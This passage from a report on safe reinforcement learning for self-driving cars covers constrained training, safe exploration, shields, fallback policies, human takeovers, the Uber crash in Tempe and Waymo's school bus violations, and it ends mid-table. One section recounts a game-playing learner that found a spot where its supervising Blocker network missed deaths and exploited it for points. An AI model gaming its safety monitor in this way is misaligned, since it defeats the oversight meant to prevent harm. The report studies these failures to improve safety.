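The step size η sets how fast the penalty per crash, λ, changes. Suppose the limit is 0.01 crashes per drive, η is 100 and λ starts at 0. The first policy crashes in 5% of drives, so λ rises to 100 × 0.04 = 4. The next policy loses 4 points of reward per crash, so it drives more carefully and crashes in 3% of drives, which raises λ to 6. The penalty keeps rising until the crash rate falls to 1%. If each round has 1,000 drives, the first two rounds include 80 crashes.

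The penalty rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit, so training can be unsafe even if the final policy is safe. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that methods based on a cost budget guarantee safety only once training has converged, and even then only with some probability.

The update also depends on observing crashes. Suppose the limit is one crash in a million drives, the policy crashes once in 100,000, and each round has 1,000 drives. Then 99% of rounds have no crash, so in those rounds the penalty on crashes falls or stays at zero, even though the policy crashes ten times as often as the limit allows.

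Safe training requires more, namely that every policy π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on meets the limit when it acts. Even then, a limit on average cost permits a great deal of harm:

0.01 crashes per drive × 1,000,000 drives = 10,000 crashes

An average also doesn't show who is harmed. If 1% of drives involve a cyclist at dusk, a policy could hit every one of those cyclists and stay within the limit. A stricter constraint rules out unsafe situations at every step. It protects people better, but it requires a way to identify unsafe situations before the learner enters them.

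### Enlarging a set of safe actions

One solution is to start with a few actions known to be safe and add others only when the data support it. A Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, suits this purpose. It uses a few measurements of an unknown function to estimate the function's value at every point, along with a range of plausible values that is narrow near the measurements and wide far from them.

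Suppose engineers on a test track want a car to learn how fast it can take a bend. The unknown function is the clearance between the car and the barrier at each speed. Before any trial, the model's estimate is 0 metres at every speed, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The engineers also assume that clearances at similar speeds are related:

ρ = correlation between two speeds = exp(−(difference in km/h)² / (2 × 10²))

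They know that 20 km/h is safe, and they measure a clearance of 2 metres there. For any other speed, the model then gives:

estimate = ρ × 2 metres

standard deviation = √(1 − ρ²) × 1 metre

worst plausible clearance = estimate − 2 × standard deviation

At 25 km/h, ρ is 0.88, the estimate is 1.76 metres and the worst plausible clearance is 0.82 metres, so the car may try that speed. At 29 km/h the worst plausible clearance is below zero, so the car may not. Each trial adds a measurement, and the engineers recalculate (ignoring measurement error):

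| Speed tried | Clearance measured | Highest speed now allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2.0 m | 28 km/h |
| 28 km/h | 1.5 m | 33 km/h |
| 33 km/h | 0.9 m | 37 km/h |

The car reaches 37 km/h without trying any speed at which a collision was plausible. If the trial at 33 km/h had left only 0.4 metres to spare, the limit would have risen to only 34 km/h.

The safety of this procedure depends on the 10 in the formula for ρ, which expresses how smoothly clearance changes with speed. With 20 instead, the model would allow 36 km/h after the first trial, and the car would hit the barrier if the tyres suddenly lost grip at 35 km/h. Even with 10, the procedure can fail if the tyres lose grip so abruptly that the trial at 33 km/h gives no sign of it.

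A safe place is useful to a moving robot only if the robot can get there and back safely. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) uses the example of a Mars rover. Its algorithm assumes a known Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the safety score can change with distance. If the ground at one point scores at least 6, the minimum safe score is 2, and the score can fall by at most 2 per metre, then everything within 2 metres is safe. The algorithm adds a place to the safe set only if the rover can reach it from the current set and return. It then sends the rover to the places on the edge of the set where the safety score is least certain.

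Murali and colleagues use a simpler estimator than a Gaussian process, which needs computation that grows with the cube of the number of measurements. On artificial grids and real Martian terrain data, their algorithm found nearly three times as many safe places as a Gaussian process method and had no safety violations.

### Checking a policy against many possible models

On the bend, each trial was a single choice of speed. In most driving each action affects the next situation, so the learner has to predict whole sequences. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fit a Gaussian process to the way a system moves and draw many versions of its dynamics that could be true. They let a policy act on the real system only if it passes this test in every version f₁, f₂ and so on:

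J_c(π, f) ≤ d − margin

The margin covers the difference between reality and the closest sampled version. A policy must also be expected to visit situations where the model's predictions are uncertain, so that running it provides new information. Exploration stops when no safe policy is informative enough.

Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the method tries stays within the cost limit. They also prove that exploration ends after a finite number of episodes (attempts at the task). The final policy is close to the best one the method can reach from its starting point by small, safe changes. The method won't find a better policy if it would have to try unsafe ones to get there.

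The method was tested in simulation on a swinging pendulum with a speed limit and on a pole balanced on a cart with a limit on how far the cart could move. With 30 sampled models and five runs of each task, the policies stayed within the limit in every episode. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks.

These tests did not meet the conditions of the proof. The theorem's formula requires far more than 30 models. For a system with seven state variables and a bound of 2, in the theorem's units, on the initial model's error, it requires at least 3.6 million models for 95% confidence. Vignola and colleagues call the formula a conservative worst case and found that far fewer models were enough in practice. The main tests also used a faster sampling method that the proof doesn't cover.

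They then tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions a second and has to reach a goal behind some tyres. Five neural networks replaced the Gaussian process, and the theorems do not apply to them. The networks first learned from 25,000 recorded steps of safe but mediocre driving, and the car then learned over 75 episodes. The team repeated the experiment three times. The car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit, while a version that used only the networks' average had higher costs.

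The limit applied to cost, defined as the energy lost in collisions, and it allowed minor contact. A car that stayed "within the limit" may therefore still have touched the tyres. Vignola and colleagues report average cost after each episode, not the number of collisions.

### Shields and fallbacks

A shield is a program that checks each action before it takes effect and replaces the unsafe ones. For example, suppose a robotaxi has 25 metres of clear road ahead. Its shield assumes that braking starts after half a second and slows the car by 6 metres per second every second:

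stopping distance = speed × 0.5 + speed² / (2 × 6)

The learned policy proposes speeding up from 12 to 14 metres per second. The shield allows this because the car could stop from 14 metres per second in about 23 metres. If the policy proposes 16 metres per second, the stopping distance is 29 metres and the shield blocks it. On a wet road where the car brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, stopping from 14 metres per second takes 31.5 metres. A shield that calculated stopping distances for a dry road would still allow that speed.

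A shield can also interfere too much. One existing shield weakens any movement towards or away from a boundary, so a robot that gets close to the boundary has trouble leaving. Magliano and colleagues changed it to weaken only movements towards the boundary, which made learning considerably faster in simulated robot tasks. The safety guarantee stays the same, but it assumes a perfect model of the robot and its constraints.

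Wendl and colleagues use a whole policy as the fallback, one that earlier training in a simulator or on recorded data has made cautious. Before each action, their program adds up the cost so far and a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the car takes this action and then hands over to the fallback:

if cost so far + pessimistic future cost < d, take the learner's action; otherwise use the fallback

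Suppose the budget is 10 and the car has already used 4. If the pessimistic estimate of an action's future cost is 5, the total would be 9, so the car takes the action. If the estimate is 7, the total would be 11, so the fallback drives instead. The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty that shrinks as the car gathers data, so the fallback takes over less often over time.

This check has to happen early, because a fallback can't help once a crash is unavoidable. Wendl and colleagues' program hands control to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the total within budget, provided the program's estimates are right.

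The learner practises in a model built from the data so far. Each practice run ends when the fallback would take over, and the learner receives as its reward a low estimate of what the fallback would earn. It therefore learns not to hand over when it can safely do better. Without this rule, the learner kept triggering the fallback and its costs stayed high.

In five simulated tasks, average harm stayed within the set limit throughout training. Each average covered 128 attempts, so single attempts may have exceeded the limit. The method also stayed within the limit when random disturbances changed its actions by up to an eighth of their full range. With a hand-written fallback that only braked, harm stayed within the limit too, but learning was slower.

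Wendl and colleagues also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around three tyres, repeating the training five times. The car ended with about twice the reward of the fallback, and its average cost stayed within budget throughout. In a second experiment, the fallback came from about ten minutes of recorded driving instead of a simulator, and the cost again stayed within budget. Like Vignola and colleagues' results for their car, these results show costs but not the number of collisions.

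Their theorem guarantees with probability 1 − δ that every episode in a training run meets the cost limit, where δ is the chance that the model's uncertainty estimate is too small somewhere. If δ is 5% and a company trains separately in each of 20 cities, it should be prepared for one run to break the limit.

### What has to be known in advance

All these methods must start with some knowledge of what is safe. If one button brings unlimited benefits and another unlimited harm, a learner with no clue which is which can only guess. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) uses this problem, called "Heaven or Hell", to show that no method can promise good results without some further assumption.

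Yang and colleagues prove a related result about enlarging a safe set. They start with a model that lists every outcome each action might have. An action belongs to the feasible zone if all its possible outcomes are safe and leave the learner with another action in the zone. The learner explores the whole zone, records the actual outcomes and calculates a larger zone. To add an action from outside the zone, it has to rule out some of that action's possible outcomes without trying it. It can do this only if data from inside the zone carry information about actions outside it, which requires an assumption such as smoothness.

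The method caused no violations in tests on three simulated control tasks. It found 100% of the truly safe zone in one task, 96% in another and 52% in the third, which used a pendulum. All three tasks used small grids of situations and actions because the computation grows too fast for much larger ones.

The results also depended heavily on the assumed Lipschitz constant. For a simple system whose true constant was 1.73, these were the shares of the safe zone that the method found:

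| Assumed constant | Share of the safe zone found |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 0.84% |

An estimate 16% too high almost stopped the learning. An estimate that is too low removes the guarantee, because the method may then rule out something that can happen. Yang and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering the estimate until the method works, but never below the true value. In most real systems nobody knows the true value, and a company that wants results has a reason to keep lowering the estimate.

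The learner's starting knowledge mattered just as much. In the same task, the learner normally began with an exact model of a small region near the starting point. Without that model, it found only 0.04% of the safe zone.

### Learning when to abstain

Most theory of learning by trial assumes that each mistake has a limited cost, so that later gains can make up for it. Liaw and Plaut drop this assumption. In each round, their learner receives an input and chooses between two actions:

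- Abstain. The reward is exactly 0, and the learner finds out nothing about what would have happened otherwise.
- Commit, which means running an existing policy. The reward is at most 1, but there is no limit to how negative it can be.

The input is a list of n numbers, and inputs farther from zero are less familiar. Committing has a positive reward at zero, and the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. Any loss near zero is therefore small, but losses far from zero might be enormous. No one is available to advise the learner.

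Liaw and Plaut measure success by regret, the total reward of a perfect chooser minus the learner's. They want the regret per round to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Mark out a trusted region that reaches a distance of ln T from zero. For a million rounds, this is about 13.8.
2. Divide the region into small cells of width T^(−1/(n+2)).
3. Abstain from everything outside the region.
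4. Inside it, commit until the data show that a cell's rewards are negative, then abstain in that cell from then on.

The last step treats each cell optimistically, so the learner still incurs losses in the trusted region. The algorithm limits the size of these losses, but with L = 1 and a million rounds, a single loss could be almost 14, compared with a maximum gain of 1.

The theorem bounds the expected regret, up to a constant factor and with σ measuring the noise in the rewards:

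(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (chance that an input lies outside the region)

The first part of the regret is the loss from learning inside the region, and the second is the benefit lost by abstaining outside it. If the inputs always come from the same distribution, both parts grow more slowly than T, so the regret per round approaches zero.

Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution is necessary but not always enough. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite, a learner that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. And if every input is very unfamiliar, no learner can do well. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, all at distance 1,000, and L is 1. Committing may earn 1 every round or lose 999 every round. A learner that commits even once could lose 999, while one that never commits could miss a total gain of 1,000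 over all the rounds.

The guarantee is also weak for complex inputs such as camera images, which have more than a million pixels each. For an input of n numbers, halving the first part of the regret per round takes 2^(n+2) times as many rounds, ignoring the logarithms. That is 8 times as many for one number, 4,096 for ten and about 5 × 10³⁰ for a hundred.

The algorithm requires that L and the noise level be known and that the inputs be independent of each other. The definition of a catastrophe also changes with T. The trusted region grows as T does, so a loss that is too large to risk in a thousand rounds becomes acceptable in a long enough series. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge this and suggest studying situations from which there is no recovery. A road death is such a situation, because no number of good drives makes up for it.

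### Which assumptions hold on a public road

| What the methods need | On a public road |
|---|---|
| A safe start | A released version has a measured record in its operating domain, but not for events it has never met. |
| Smooth effects with a known limit | Roughly true of braking on one surface. False when the car reaches ice, or when a small change in light makes it miss a cyclist. |
| A model with a known margin of error | Engineers know the car's own physics well. They have no reliable bound on what other people will do. |
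| A fallback that is safe from the car's current position | Slowing down usually helps, but stopping in a motorway lane or on a level crossing can cause a crash. |
| A cost the system can measure | The car registers an impact, but perhaps not a near miss with someone it failed to detect. |
| Stable conditions | Weather, roadworks and the mix of traffic keep changing. |

The assumptions hold best for the car's own movement. For example, a company could let a car learn how firmly to brake on wet roads. The car can measure the result directly, the physics is well understood, and the car can fall back on the old setting. Making small changes to that setting, in places with plenty of room, would be much like the trials on the bend.

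The safety guarantees are least reliable when the car has to recognise other people and predict what they will do. If the car doesn't detect a cyclist, a shield that uses the same detector will register the lane as empty and let the car go ahead. Pessimism about uncertain predictions doesn't help when all the networks agree on a wrong prediction. A person in the car might see the cyclist, and human overseers are a common fallback, but no theorem guarantees that they will react in time.

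Abstaining is also harder for a moving car than for Liaw and Plaut's learner. The car can refuse an unfamiliar route before it sets off, and the reward for refusing is close to zero. But once it is among the cones of a closed exit ramp, every choice carries some risk, including stopping.

The race-car results show that a machine can improve through real trials while keeping its average harm within a set limit. But they come from a small car on a track with no bystanders, where light contact with a tyre was acceptable and happened often enough to measure. Road deaths are too rare for a company to check whether each new policy keeps them below a limit. The company has to limit something more frequent, such as hard braking or close passes, and assume that fewer of these will mean fewer deaths.

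## Letting people step in before the error does damage

A person watching the road may see a cyclist whom the car's detector has missed and take control in time to prevent a crash. Such a takeover, also called a disengagement or an intervention, leaves a record of where the policy went wrong.

### What a takeover teaches

Suppose the car heads for the cones of the closed exit ramp and its driver grabs the wheel. The seconds before the takeover show how the policy's own driving led to the error, which recordings of careful drivers rarely include. The seconds after it show what the policy still needs to learn, how to get from the mouth of the ramp back onto the motorway.

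Takeovers are unreliable labels, however. Drivers also take over because they are in a hurry or prefer another lane, and they overlook some real errors. Suppose drivers take over 1,000 times in a week, 90 of those takeovers prevent a real error, and the drivers miss 10 other errors. A training program that treats every takeover as an error by the car and all other driving as good will mislabel 910 takeovers as errors and the 10 missed errors as good driving.

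The correction itself can be poor, especially at the start. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) discarded the first moments of each takeover in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a study of up to 96 robots, because people may hesitate or move the controls abruptly. They also left out the samples that the policy fitted worst, roughly 5–10% of the data. They acknowledge that a bad fit doesn't prove the person was wrong, so this filter may also remove correct but unusual actions.

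*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes another approach, called RLIF, which treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward in reinforcement learning. The person's corrections no longer have to be almost perfect, but the person does have to take over at the right times.

### An algorithm that learns from takeovers

In the original DAgger, a weighted coin toss can decide at each step whether the teacher's action or the learner's takes effect. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this works badly for human teachers, because a steering wheel that responds only some of the time seems to lag, and people start to overcorrect. In their "human-gated" version, the person decides when to take over and then has sole control until they hand it back.

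1. Train a first policy on recordings of a person driving.
2. Let the policy drive while the person watches.
3. When the person judges the situation unsafe, they take over and steer the car back to safety.
4. Save the person's actions during the recovery, each paired with what the policy observed at that moment. Save nothing from the stretches that the policy drove.
5. Record the policy's doubt at the moment of takeover. The policy consists of several networks, and doubt measures how much their outputs differ.
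6. Add the new data to the old, retrain the policy on everything, and return to step 2.

For a policy that sets steering and speed, the doubt is:

doubt = √(v₁² + v₂²)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the networks' steering and speed commands. After the last round, the program sets a threshold by averaging the doubt over the final quarter of the takeovers. If those values were 0.3 and 0.5, the threshold would be 0.4. Kelly and colleagues suggest that a finished policy could hand control to a more cautious program whenever its doubt exceeds this threshold.

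The tests of HG-DAgger used a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 metres. Each policy started with 10,000 recorded actions and received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the original DAgger or plain imitation, with fewer collisions and departures from the road. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, as the learner drove more of the time. The tests also used a real car, with simulated obstacles and a separate safety driver on board.

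HG-DAgger collected fewer than 2,000 actions in the final round because the policy rarely needed help. Kelly and colleagues warn that the method doesn't suit tasks in which a person can't recognise danger and react quickly.

### Training a program to replace the person

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to replace a human supervisor with a program. They wanted a reinforcement learner to master a video game without causing any catastrophes, even at the start of training. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the learner chose a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the learner received a penalty. A network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and supervised the learner at normal speed for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

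They defined a catastrophe for each of three games. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders shooting one's own barriers, and in Road Runner dying on the first level. A learner without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the Blocker supervising, the learner caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

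Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them, but this worked less well, and the learner never stopped causing them. In Pong, the network kept forgetting what it had learned from the penalty and had to cause another catastrophe to relearn it.

The Blocker also had a weakness in Road Runner, where dying at the right moment lets a player repeat part of the first level and collect more points. After 16 million frames, the learner found that it could do this by waiting in the top right corner of the screen, where an early version of the Blocker failed to recognise the danger. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting human labelling mistakes in the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker let through only a twentieth as many deaths.

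The main obstacle was labour, which they estimated with a simple formula:

time = seconds per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong this gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. A learner already good at avoiding catastrophes would attempt one only about every 100,000 frames, so collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the estimate is at least a year.

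The experiment was also easier than driving because the game could run slowly enough for a person to keep up, and a single action at the last moment could always prevent the catastrophe. On a road, the decisive mistake may come several seconds before the crash.

### Fleets that learn from their own attempts

Human labour also limits robot fleets, since more robots need more people to correct them. Yu and colleagues therefore used corrections only to prepare a starting policy, and the robots then learned from their own attempts.

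An operator marks each attempt as a success or a failure. After a failure, a program takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the attempt ended and searches the fleet's successful attempts for the ten most similar stretches. The shared policy then trains more often on the actions in those stretches and never imitates the failed attempt.

Yu and colleagues tested each policy 120 times, on two robots that had collected no training data. "Remote control" in the table means people operating the robots for the same tasks.

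| Task | Training robots | Success at start | Success after learning | People by remote control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Plugging in a charger and moving a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Screwing a stool together | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone and accessories | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

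The phone-packing task shows the effect of fleet size most clearly:

| Training robots | Success after learning |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

With four or eight robots, the policy ended up worse than it started. Yu and colleagues suggest that small fleets may not collect enough varied successes to match their failures. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets collected more data, and the gains may come from that rather than from the number of robots. The last increase, from 64 to 96 robots, added four successes in 120 trials, which could be chance.

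They also compared their method with two others that still used human corrections. RECAP, which learned from data collected by many robots, averaged about 86% across the five tasks. RLT, which learned on a single robot, averaged 85%, against 97% for the new method. But these comparisons don't isolate the benefit of removing corrections. In phone packing, RLT learned from about 40 attempts, whereas the 96 robots made 9,834 in one day.

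An earlier fleet system kept its human supervisors. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots for eight tasks, including restocking shelves and making tea. The policy learned from the robots' successes and failures as well as from the supervisors' takeovers. After about 60 robot-hours, its average score was 95%. On tasks lasting three to five minutes, it scored 91%, compared with 73% for a version of HG-DAgger. On these longer tasks, a step with a small flaw or one retry earned half marks, so the scores are not strictly success rates.

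Failures did little damage in any of these experiments. When a robot misplaced a phone or dropped a screw, someone reset the table. If the 96 robots had kept failing at their initial rate of about one attempt in five, they would have failed some 2,000 times that day. Müller, Brahmbhatt and colleagues (2024), in *OpenBot-Fleet*, sent 72 wheeled robots costing $100 each into people's homes. The robots had tough plastic shells, and a collision only ended the attempt. Further learning in new environments raised the success rate from 60% to 82.5%.

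A robotaxi company can't collect thousands of collisions this way. It would also struggle to label every drive, since a car that passes within 40 centimetres of a cyclist without anyone noticing still completes its trip. If no car in the fleet has handled a situation well, there is no successful attempt to imitate.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with a paid operator in the driver's seat to take over if needed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not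 Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* adds detail about the moment 1.2 seconds before impact.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 minutes | The car began driving itself. |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected Herzberg, but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. |
| 1.2 seconds | The system classified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path. |
| About 1 second | The operator looked back at the road. |
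| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer left. |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. |

The car had approached at 45 mph, fast enough to cover about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds. A driver who reacted within a second and braked at 6 metres per second squared could have stopped in about 54 metres. Herzberg may have been harder for a person to see than for the car's sensors to detect, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

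At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was too close to stop. By a rough calculation, the same braking from that point would still have lowered the impact speed to about 24 mph. But Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when a collision was unavoidable, and relied on the operator instead. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

The operator had been looking down towards her phone. A camera was filming her, but the recording could have helped Herzberg only if someone had acted on it in time. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and described such long distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency". It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and doing too little to counter complacency. Other factors were Herzberg's crossing while impaired by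 drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

The car's log contains a human correction, but it began 0.02 seconds before impact, too late to protect Herzberg or to give the policy an example of how to avoid her.

### Fewer errors, less practice

As the software improves, its supervisor has less to do. In the Pong experiment, the person initially had to block an action about every two minutes. If they had kept watching at the same speed after the learner improved, they would have waited about 22 hours between blocks.

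The number of crashes depends on both the software and the person:

crashes per mile = dangerous errors per mile × chance that the supervisor misses one

Suppose the software makes a dangerous error every 100 miles and the supervisor misses 1% of them. The car then crashes once every 10,000 miles. A new version makes an error only every 10,000 miles, but the supervisor has come to trust it and misses 20%. The car now crashes once every 50,000 miles, which is only five times less often, even though the software makes errors 100 times less often. Crashes would increase only if the supervisor's miss rate rose more than 100-fold, which can't happen here because it started at 1%.

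These miss rates are invented. The Tempe crash shows that attention can fail within 19 minutes, even when watching the road is someone's job, but one crash can't show how quickly attention fades as takeovers become rarer.

Owners who supervise their own cars face the same problem without an employer to train or check on them. Tesla's customers drove 29 million miles a day with its supervised system in April 2026, which at an average of 30 miles an hour would require nearly a million hours of attention a day. The carmaker can monitor and warn drivers, but it can't assign a second person to the car or shorten the owner's shift. Owners also take over for their own reasons, so their takeovers are probably noisier labels than those of trained test drivers.

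### Help from a distance

Driverless robotaxis have no supervisor on board, but they can request help from a person elsewhere. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. The assistants advise the car's software but do not drive. About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in the Philippines. A specially trained team in the US responds to collisions.

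With one assistant for about 43 cars, nobody can watch each car continuously. The arrangement works if requests are short and spread out. If every car requested help at once and each answer took 30 seconds, the last cars would wait more than 20 minutes. A single event can affect many cars at once. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes a San Francisco blackout during which hundreds of Waymo's cars stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles.

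The public doesn't know how often robotaxis need this help. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene, according to *Remote Backseat Operators*, which Senator Markey's office (2026) published in March. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of a company's safety record depends on its remote staff.

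The companies also described very different practices. Waymo was the only one with assistants overseas, and a substantial share of its assistants had no US driving licence. The connection delay between car and assistant varied widely, and each company set its own limit for a safe delay. SOFX's *AV Companies Hid Their Human Backstop From the Public, Senate Report Finds* (2026) reports that only Tesla authorised its remote staff to drive its robotaxis directly. Delay matters most when staff drive the car directly, because a car at 30 miles an hour travels nearly 7 metres in half a second. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and said he was working on legislation.

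Remote advice suits a car that has stopped and can wait, such as one facing an unfamiliar road closure. Remote advice can't replace a driver who brakes within a second. The car also has to recognise that it needs help, and the answer it gets may be wrong, as it was when a car in Austin asked about a stopped school bus.

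## A documented failure: robotaxis and stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. The bus flashes red lights and swings out a hinged stop sign, called a stop arm. On a two-lane road without a median, traffic in both directions has to wait. In the autumn of 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped for such buses but drove on too early. Letters and reports from Waymo, two federal agencies and the school district in Austin, Texas, document the update that created this error, the repair, and the violations that came after the repair.

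### How an update created the error

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company's formal notice to NHTSA, traces the fault to two parts of the software. One is a feature that keeps the cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. It had been in the cars for some time without causing this problem. The other part predicts what other road users intend to do, and Waymo changed its method in a release dated 20 August 2025. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After that, an encounter could go as follows:

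1. The car detects a school bus with its lights flashing and stops, or begins to stop.
2. The new prediction method indicates that the car is in the way of the bus, or of another priority vehicle.
3. The feature for priority vehicles makes the car move on to clear the path.
4. The car passes the bus while the stop arm is still out.

Each part makes sense on its own, since a car blocking a city bus should move. The failure was a regression, meaning a fault that a new version introduces. It fits Wentworth's argument that late failures come from interactions between parts, and testing either part alone could have missed it.

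The release should also have passed the safety review that Waymo requires for every update. Peña (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, described three layers of approval in his *Written Testimony* to the US Senate. The leads of twelve safety methods judge the system against set criteria, a committee of senior leaders combines their results, and a Safety Board decides.

Waymo hasn't explained publicly why its tests missed the fault. The summer break may have contributed, because most American schools close then and the fleet would have met few stopped school buses in the weeks before the release. Recordings from the spring could have made up for this if someone had selected them.

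### Who noticed

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the new prediction method |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on |
| October | Waymo's engineers find the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its next regular release |
| 5–17 November | The cars receive the fix in stages |
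| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first event, and its engineers found the cause while studying a rise in similar ones. The company's learning loop therefore did part of its job. But much of the public evidence came from other people's cameras. Also on 22 September, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus near children who were getting off, and a video of it led to NHTSA's investigation. (Waymo gave no location for its first known event, so the two may be the same.)

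The video also prompted Austin's school district to check its own recordings, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. None of the district's bus drivers had reported the cars. All 519 of the district's buses have cameras. A contractor's software flags possible violations, the contractor's staff discard doubtful clips, and school police decide whether to mail a citation. This process resembles the trigger, selection and labelling steps of a fleet's own loop, but the district set it up to catch human drivers. The cameras also record a Waymo that pulls away gently because its software treated driving on as correct, which a trigger for hard braking or an impact would miss.

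NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the district's cameras had recorded 12 violations by the time its lawyers wrote to Waymo on 29 October. Three weeks later, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) put the count at 19, an average of 1.5 a week since the start of the school year. In one recent case, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

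Five of the 19 violations came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reassured the district about its software updates. The district concluded that the updates were not working. But the latest of the 19 happened on 14 November, three days before the last cars received the fix, so some or all of the five may have involved cars still running the old version. Violations after 17 November are better evidence of whether the fix worked.

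By the time Waymo filed the recall, every affected car had been running the fix for more than three weeks. Waymo owns the cars and updates them remotely, so by filing it formally admitted a safety defect but did not change how the cars drove.

### Violations after the fix

In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo brought two cars and tested for four hours. Waymo called the session a joint effort to collect data on different light patterns and conditions. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, and the district's count reached 24.

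These events show that the problem continued, but the fix may still have reduced it. There were about five school weeks between 17 November and mid-January, after subtracting roughly three for holidays. At the earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week, the district would have recorded about eight. It recorded four or five, depending on the date of the 20th violation. That count is consistent with the "material improvement" Waymo described, but if the rate had not changed, a count this low would still occur by chance between 10% and 20% of the time.

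The violation on 12 January had a different cause from the one in the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video. Just before 8 a.m., in clear weather, a bus stopped on a wide street in Austin with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human-driven cars then passed the bus.

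The Waymo sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, without a crash.

The car stopped correctly, but a human assistant then made the outcome worse. Waymo's cars can reject an assistant's suggestion, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), but this one did not. Waiting would have done little harm, since the car had no passenger and a bus usually moves off within a minute or two. A rule that keeps the car still until a second assistant agrees, or until the bus moves, would have prevented this violation.

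The NTSB is also investigating an event two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the agency has since added an event from 25 March. The agency has not yet determined a probable cause for any of these events.

### Several faults under one label

Robotaxis passed stopped school buses for several reasons. The November fix gave staying stopped for a school bus with active signals priority over clearing the way for other vehicles, but this rule can work only if the car has recognised the signals.

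| What the car did | Published explanation | Would the new rule prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
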